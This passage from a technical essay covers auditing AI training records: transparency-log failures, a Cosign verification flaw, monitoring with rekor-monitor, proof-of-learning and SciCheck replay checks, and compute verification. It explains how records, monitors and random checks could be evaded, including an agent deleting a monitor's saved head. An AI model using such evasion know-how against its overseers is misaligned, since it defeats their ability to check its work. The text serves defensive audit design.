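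The library also detected all 2,000 alterations in a tampering test (500 each of edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events). As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from the design of a hash chain, so the test mainly shows that the code works. The test did not cover the case where someone changes an event and then recomputes the whole chain. AuditWeave cannot detect that by itself, and Nakrani leaves the remedy, publishing the last hash elsewhere, to future work. The checks in the paper would apparently also miss the removal of the newest events, since a shortened chain is still valid. A witnessed tree head would deal with both problems.

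Nakrani did not test whether reviewers find evidence faster or make fewer mistakes with the navigator, although this is the library's main purpose. The navigator follows only recorded links, so it would not find the five unlinked evaluations.

*Poster: Towards ProofWeave* (2026) describes a system that focuses more on missing evidence. Its case study records the runs of RepoAudit, a program that uses a language model to look for bugs in code, and arranges the records as a graph. Reviewers can search the graph for incomplete runs, missing validation steps, outdated evidence and unexpected changes between runs. For the medicines model, a similar search could list every training run without an evaluation.

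### What a failed check can mean

Most failed checks could have either an innocent or a malicious cause. The auditor should save the signed heads, the records and the proofs before reporting a failure, because the company may change its systems while investigating.

| Failure | Possible malice | Ordinary fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion proof fails | Somebody changed the record or never logged it | Wrong salt or entry number, or a database changed the record's format | Get the exact original bytes and repeat the check with another program |
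| Consistency proof fails | The company rewrote old entries or keeps two logs | A restored backup, a corrupted hash or a head from another log | Compare both signed heads with the witnesses' copies and suspend reliance on the log |
| Valid signature by an unexpected identity | Somebody stole a key or signed their own version | Someone renamed a job, or an engineer signed through a browser login | Check the list of signers for that date and find everything else the identity signed |
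| Missing sequence number | Somebody withheld an unwelcome run | The recorder failed, or two schedulers shared a counter | Check the scheduler, the storage system and the meters |
| Stale tree head | The company is hiding newer entries | Witnesses were offline, or a server returned an old copy | Ask the witnesses for the latest head they cosigned |
| Hash with no data behind it | Somebody deleted evidence | The retention period ended, a patient requested erasure, or a disk failed | Check the retention settings, erasure records and other copies |

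Public certificate logs fail much more often because of ordinary faults than because of security compromises. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Only one came from a security compromise. Six came from asynchronous merging, where a log issues a promise to add an entry and adds it later, and Ayer thinks this probably caused four more failures with no established cause. Another six came from unsuitable data storage, and two came from cosmic rays.

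These figures are a poor guide to how often a company would cheat in a log of its own work. The operator of a certificate log gains little from hiding somebody else's certificate, but the medicines company might lose sales if customers saw the 0.71. Based on the figures, auditors should still expect innocent failures regularly.

One fault can also make several checks fail. The developer mdproctor describes a system in which several customers shared a counter, so one customer's three records got the numbers 1, 3 and 5. The program looked for them at those positions in a tree that had only three leaves. An auditor would have seen missing numbers and failed inclusion proofs, although every record was there.

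A record can also be missing because the log could not accept it. Van Pelt (2026) reported in *halloumi2026h1 issue* that a certificate log run by IPng began returning errors in March 2026 when it could not store new entries. A pipeline that keeps running through such an outage without a local queue loses records. The auditor can compare the time of the missing job with the log's error messages, but messages stored only on the company's own servers are weak evidence.

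A failed consistency proof between two genuine heads of the same log is more serious. Ayer's count includes four certificate logs that signed inconsistent heads, and all four had to close. The company may have an innocent explanation, but it should have to provide evidence for it, because the auditor can no longer rely on the log to check it.

### A valid proof for the wrong entry

The checking software can also have flaws. In January 2026, Sigstore's developers disclosed one in Cosign. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026), Cosign should compare a Rekor entry with the file's hash, the signature and the signer's public key, but under certain settings it skipped these comparisons and accepted any genuine Rekor entry.

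Suppose an attacker steals the evaluation job's key and signs a version of record 7 with a score of 0.91. Normally the attacker would also have to log the signature in Rekor, where the company could find it. With the flawed version of Cosign, the attacker could instead attach the Rekor entry for an unrelated software package. Cosign would verify that this entry was genuine and accept the attacker's version of record 7, and the company's monitor would find no sign of the theft.

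Cosign was vulnerable with its default settings in version 2 but not in version 3. OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026) lists 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 as the fixed versions. The official record, MITRE's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* (2026), rates the severity as medium (5.5 out of 10). That seems low for an auditor, who runs the check mainly to learn whether somebody logged the signature.

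The developers had fixed the same problem before. GCVE's *CVE-2022-36056* lists the earlier flaw in versions before 1.12.0, and GitLab reports that a later reorganisation of the code reintroduced it. The developers have added a test to prevent another recurrence.

Auditors can run a similar test by presenting record 7 with the valid proof for record 6. If the verifier accepts the pair, it isn't checking that the proof belongs to the record. An auditor should run this test before each audit and note the verifier's version in the report. If someone later finds a flaw like this one, the auditor can tell which old audits to repeat, and can repeat them with little effort if the company kept the signatures and proofs.

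### Two wrong entries that nobody could correct

In September 2025, IPng retired a certificate log called Halloumi 2026h2 about two weeks after launching it. IPng reports that a bug in TesseraCT, the log software from Google's TrustFabric team, put incorrect data in the log at entries 4,357,956 and 4,552,365.

Some certificate authorities used a separate certificate to sign the preliminary version of a website's certificate. According to transparency-dev's release notes, TesseraCT mishandled preliminary certificates signed this way, and any log that had stored one had to close because it no longer complied with the specification. The faulty field was probably the hash of the issuer's key, which is part of the leaf. Philippe Boneff of the TesseraCT team, replying to Suvorov (2026) in *Trust Model for CT Logs?*, advised monitors to check this field because a wrong value compromises the tree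 and such failures had happened before.

A consistency check alone would not have revealed the fault, because the log could contain these two entries and still append new ones correctly. To find it, someone had to work out what each entry should have contained. The release notes credit AGWA, Ayer's username, with reporting the bug.

The medicines company's recorder could make a similar mistake. A bug might make it put the existing model's hash in record 6 instead of the new checkpoint's hash. Every proof for record 6 would still pass, so a second program, preferably by a different developer, should hash the checkpoint and compare the result with record 6 before the evaluation starts. If the recorder did this check with the same code, it would probably repeat the mistake.

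The company could correct a wrong record without closing its log. Certificate logs must follow a common specification, but a private log can allow corrections. The company would append a new record with the wrong entry's number, the correct hash and the reason for the change, and the auditor would read both records. This works only if the company still has the original record's exact bytes. Otherwise the auditor has to report the link as unresolved.

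IPng opened a replacement log under a new name and, according to its current page, still serves the old one from an archive, marked as retired because of the bug. A company that closes a log should likewise keep it readable for as long as its models matter. It should also put the old log's last cosigned head in the new log's first entry, so that an auditor can follow a model's lineage across both.

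### Monitoring between audits

An auditor who visits once a year may discover a stolen key months too late. Monitoring software can check the log continuously, and Sigstore's rekor-monitor does this for Rekor. According to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*, the program checks that the current tree head is consistent with the one it last saved. It can also search the entries for particular signers, identified by the name in a certificate, the identity provider, the build file that started the job, or the fingerprint of a key. It reports matches by email or by opening a GitHub issue. In Sigstore's example, the program runs every hour.

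Trail of Bits has prepared rekor-monitor for production use and added checks that certificates come from a trusted authority. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it, but a hosted service that sends alerts to subscribers was only a suggestion in December 2025. For companies with a private Rekor log, Red Hat describes a setup that sends rekor-monitor's results to an ordinary alerting system.

The monitor must keep its saved head somewhere safe. In Sigstore's example, GitHub stores the head for 14 days by default, and this period must be longer than the time between runs. Sigstore's *Rekor Log Monitor* warns that the program starts from the latest head, so users have to search older entries separately. An agent that could delete the saved head might therefore make the monitor start over and miss an alteration.

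The medicines company's monitor should find 24 entries a day in Rekor from the identity that publishes the private log's hourly hashes, and none from the company's other identities. In the private log, the evaluation job often signs legitimate records, so people would soon ignore the alerts if every signature triggered one. The monitor should compare signatures with the scheduler's job numbers and report only those without a matching job.

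rekor-monitor can also watch the log in which Sigstore's certificate authority records the certificates it issues. This would have helped against the Cosign flaw. An attacker who had stolen the job's identity could leave the signature out of Rekor but would still need a certificate to sign with. An attacker with a stolen long-lived key would not need a new certificate, so this check would miss them.

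These alerts would suit the company's pipeline:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A consistency check fails | Stop all releases immediately and save both heads |
| The evaluation or release job's identity signs without a matching job | Block the identity immediately and review its recent signatures |
| No new cosigned head appears for two hours | Check the log and the witnesses, and hold releases |
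| A stored record no longer matches its leaf | Investigate the same day and look for another copy |
| A job passes its deadline without an end record | Ask the job's owner the next working day |
| Somebody evaluates the same checkpoint again | Show all the results to whoever approves the release |

The monitor has to reread old entries to notice a stored record that no longer matches. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, reports that a certificate log run by Let's Encrypt served wrong data for 370 old entries after a database migration. The fault lasted more than three months before Cloudflare, an internet services company, reported it. Most monitors read only new entries, so they had checked these before the data changed. Gable points out that a dishonest operator could do this deliberately, by showing later readers something else once the monitors had read an entry.

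Let's Encrypt scanned about 160 million log entries in under eight hours, or roughly 5,700 a second, to find the wrong ones, and recovered the correct data from Google's copy of the log. At that rate, the company could reread a log of a million entries in about three minutes, so a nightly scan is practical. Rehashing all the stored model files would take longer and could run once a month.

An alert is useful only if it reaches somebody who will act on it. In July 2025, outsiders noticed that some of Cloudflare's certificate logs were missing tiles. Valenta (2025) acknowledged in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that the company's own monitor had detected and logged the problem but sent no alert. The medicines company can test its alerts by signing a harmless record without a job number and seeing who responds. It should also send failed consistency checks directly to the auditor,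 because an employee who rewrote the log could close the alert as a false alarm.

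## Testing whether the logged training took place

An auditor can trace the released medicines model back to record 1 without finding a fault, even if the training run in record 5 never happened. The hashes show that the company has not changed its records and that record 6 identifies the weights on sale, but not that running the code in record 2 on the data in record 1 produces those weights. The company could have copied a competitor's model and written a plausible record 5 for it, and meters would show only that its processors were busy.

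A smaller fraud, training the model on the safety test, is more tempting. The run goes through 40,000 examples twice in 20,000 steps, so each step uses four examples. The company could show the model all 100 test questions twice in 50 undeclared steps. If the score then rose to 0.91, the evaluation job would record it correctly.

In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in their hash-chained training ledger. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) treats intact records as necessary for checking the computation, because rerunning a step proves little if the company can first replace the stored weights.

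### Why repeating the run does not settle it

Even an honest company would fail a test that trained the model again and compared the results. Training from scratch starts with random weights, and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two runs from different random starts end in different, equally valid weights, even if both follow the same procedure.

An auditor could start from the same existing model as the medicines company and use the same order of examples, but the results would still differ because tiny rounding differences grow from step to step. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, repeated a 78,000-step run of a small image classifier from the same start and with the same batches. The two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models trained independently. When they repeated single steps, the difference was about 0.1% of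 that distance. A short stretch of training can therefore be repeated much more closely than a whole run.

### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues built their method on this difference. During training, the company saves the weights every *k* steps and logs the settings, the examples in each batch and the hashes of those examples. A verifier later loads a saved model checkpoint, reruns the next *k* steps and accepts the result if

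‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

W is the next checkpoint in the log, and W′ is the verifier's own result. The tolerance δ must be larger than the rounding error expected from an honest run but well below the distance between unrelated models.

To save work, the verifier reruns only the largest updates in each epoch. Honest updates tend to be small, whereas someone who fabricates a training history for stolen weights may need a few large ones. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a proof as well. The medicines company could supply one only if the publisher of its starting model had kept such a log.

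Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training, but later research, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), found ways to forge one with less work. A forger who knows a fixed rule for choosing which segments to check can focus on making those segments convincing, which is a good reason to choose them at random.

### How SciCheck works

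SciCheck, from November 2026, is meant for research projects in which one scientist trains a model and another verifies the run. It works as follows:

1. The trainer experiments freely, without logging anything, and then posts a blueprint to a shared tamper-evident log. The blueprint fixes the data, model design, settings and procedure for one run.
2. The trainer carries out the run in segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the trainer saves the starting state, the list of batches and the final weights.
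3. After each epoch, the trainer puts that epoch's model checkpoints into a Merkle tree and logs the root.
4. A random value that did not exist before this commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, selects the segments to check.
5. The verifier compares the saved data with the root, reruns the selected segments and measures the error in each.

The error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

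Here *w* is the weights at the start of the segment, *w′* is the committed weights at the end, and *ŵ* is the weights the verifier obtains. The error is 0 if *ŵ* matches *w′* exactly, and 1 if the trainer skipped the segment and committed the same weights for its start and end. The verifier sets the tolerance by repeating segments of their own run.

Rejected blueprints stay in the log, so a trainer who submits six runs cannot later claim to have submitted only one. The medicines company could use records 1 to 4 as its blueprint if it logged them before training started.

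SciCheck also has a statistical check of the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes in a step. The trainer submits summary statistics for every step, including

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

where ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. If a saboteur reverses the sign of a fraction *f* of the entries, η falls to about (1 − 2*f*)² of its honest value. Reversing 10% leaves 64%, and reversing 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects a run whose average η is below 40% of the average in the verifier's own run.

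The weakness of these statistics is that the trainer supplies them and can copy them from an honest run. Nguyen and colleagues tried several statistical detectors on fabricated runs. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the detectors rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

### What SciCheck detected

Nguyen and colleagues carried out 2,700 training runs on small networks with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The scores below come from the 1,620 runs of the main experiment. They used the other runs to test the effect of changing the verifier's run. Some trainers reversed gradients, some corrupted their training data, and some stopped early and made up the rest of the run. The verifier checked ten segments per run.

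The F1 score combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

| Network and task | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Runs accepted with 10% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, particle physics data | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
| Image network, cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
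| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

SciCheck caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, because these attacks affected every segment. It missed only some fabricated runs, and it caught every one in which half the steps were invented. Nearly all of this success came from rerunning segments, which on its own did as well as the full system for two of the networks and slightly better for the third.

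Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once, mainly because the verifier trains a complete reference run. Rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. For a large model, an auditor would do better to skip the reference run and set the tolerance by running a few segments twice on the type of hardware the company used.

Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who design their logs to pass the rerun. For the image network, the tolerance had to be as high as 0.84 in some cases because its computations were not exactly repeatable, so subtle tampering could go undetected.

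### How many segments to check

The calculation is the same as for a random sample of agents' records. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated, *k* checks find at least one of them with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

With *s* at 10%, 30 checks give 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

| Share fabricated | Detected with 10 checks | Detected with 30 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
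| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that a fabricated segment always fails when the verifier reruns it. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, which favours large models. A run of a million steps has 20,000 segments of 50 steps, so 299 checks cover 1.5% of it. The medicines run has only 400 segments. Because the auditor never picks the same segment twice, 211 checks give a 95% chance of detection when 1% of the segments are fabricated, but that is still more than half the run.

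The 50 steps with the safety questions fit into a single segment. An auditor who checks 30 of the 400 segments has a 7.5% chance of picking it. Random checks limit how much of a run the company can fake, but they are unlikely to find one bad segment. To find out whether the model has seen the test, the auditor would do better to write 100 new questions.

### Committing before the draw

These probabilities hold only if the company has committed to the whole run before it can learn which segments the auditor will check. Otherwise it can compute those segments honestly and invent the rest.

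After each epoch, SciCheck randomly selects segments to check so that the trainer can delete the other checkpoints, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed, the trainer knows after the last selection that nobody will check the remaining epochs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that earlier selections don't help the trainer predict later ones. They have not built the log, and in their experiments they selected the segments at the start of each run.

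The company must not be able to influence the random value either. If the draw depended only on the root of the company's own log, the company could keep changing one salt, recomputing the root and checking which segments it selects. With 10% of the run fabricated and 30 checks, about one draw in 24 misses every fabricated segment, so the company would soon find a root that produces such a draw. The auditor should wait until witnesses have cosigned a head that covers the last checkpoint, and only then draw the segments, using a later block's hash or dice thrown in front of both sides.

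The auditor must also check that each segment starts with the previous segment's final weights, and that the last segment ends with the model in record 6. SciCheck does not yet require these checks, so a trainer could commit an honest run and submit a different model.

### Rounding differences between machines

The tolerance could be zero if every machine gave exactly the same result. Computers round after almost every operation, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two they add first. Writing ⊕ for addition with rounding,

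(a ⊕ b) ⊕ c ≠ a ⊕ (b ⊕ c) in general.

A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Machines also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero and in how they generate random numbers.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They work at Gensyn, which develops software for this purpose. The software fixes the order of every sum and of the training data, so an auditor can replay a step of the 48-GPU run on a single machine and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published the data, a model checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, and hopes that many volunteers will together check the whole run.

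Training took about five times as long as with ordinary optimised software, a slowdown that a developer competing on speed is unlikely to accept for a frontier model. Hashing the model's state added six seconds to steps of about 22 seconds. Each step uses 4.7 million tokens (pieces of text), so at the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, replaying one step would take a single GPU of the same type about 15 minutes. The software library is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn's code.

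Other researchers adapt the check rather than the training software. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA's GPUs on an ordinary processor, at least for matrix multiplication. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows for the variation found in honest runs.

### Storing the checkpoints

To let an auditor rerun any segment, the company has to keep the model's state at the start of each one. For the medicines model, 400 checkpoints of 120 gigabytes take up 48 terabytes, which would cost $960 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. With segments of 500 steps, the company would need a tenth of the storage, but each check would take ten times as long and rounding errors would have more steps over which to grow.

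For a model the size of Llama-3.1-405B, one checkpoint with its optimizer state might take up 9 terabytes, and storing a thousand of them would cost about $180,000 a month. A frontier developer can afford that. The auditor has the harder task, because rerunning even one segment requires a cluster large enough to hold the model.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this storage by checking the run while it is in progress. At every step, its software writes a small fingerprint of the weights to a signed, append-only log, and it immediately replays a random 1% of the steps. In tests with models of up to 2 billion parameters, a run split across two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. If an attack alters 299 steps, the formula above gives a 95% chance that at least one of them is replayed.

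The replay happens on the trainer's own machine, so outsiders have to trust the program that signs the results. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume the trainer can't imitate or modify the program. That may be enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but a company with a valuable model would have far more reason to break the disguise.

### Keeping the model secret

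Replaying selected training steps exposes their weights, data and methods, which a frontier developer may refuse to show anyone. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* lets a customer choose layers and steps and recomputes only those, inside trusted hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the replay. It lets the company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, the company can prove that a training step on committed data turned one committed set of weights into the next. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning with a small adapter the natural starting point, because only a few added weights change and the large model stays fixed. Another kind of proof takes less computation, but it shows only that the final model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses, not how the company trained it.

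Full proofs are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving all 20,000 steps for an 8-billion-parameter medicines model could take about six months. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), earlier proof systems also revealed the model's architecture, which developers often treat as a trade secret.

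### Training that depends on the outside world

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. During an attempt it may search the web, run an experiment or ask a person. An auditor who reruns a segment of the training a month later may get different answers. The company can log the original answers for the auditor to use, but it could have invented them.

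In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove that, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all computations that use answers from an outside source. They also prove that this limit disappears if the source signs each answer. A company could have its own tools sign their answers and keep the signing key away from the training team, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds the key. Few websites sign their pages in a form that an auditor could check later. Liu and Sharma's method does not help here because it covers only updates that depend solely on the recorded inputs.

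### Verifying that no other training took place

Governments that agree to limit AI development would need to know whether developers are running undeclared training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that many rules apply above a certain amount of training computation, but that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large initial training runs and warns that their size is unlikely to remain a good enough measure of danger.

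Several proposals extend the idea of committing first and checking at random from one run to a whole data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a device hashes and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving the data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared work matches this traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar design in which inspectors rerun random samples of the committed records on machines cut off from any network. Zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback if they mature.

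Electrical measurements offer a check that does not depend on the developer's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current drawn by a GPU and built a monitor by fitting a model to the pattern during permitted work (idling and answering queries). The monitor detected, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with permitted work. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but if the same rate held for each of 10,000 GPUs, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator can also blind the monitor without triggering an alarm by secretly training a model while the inspectors record the permitted pattern.

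All these methods apply to data centres that inspectors know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rival states, leaves secret data centres out of scope and says that solutions for them will probably be more political than technical.
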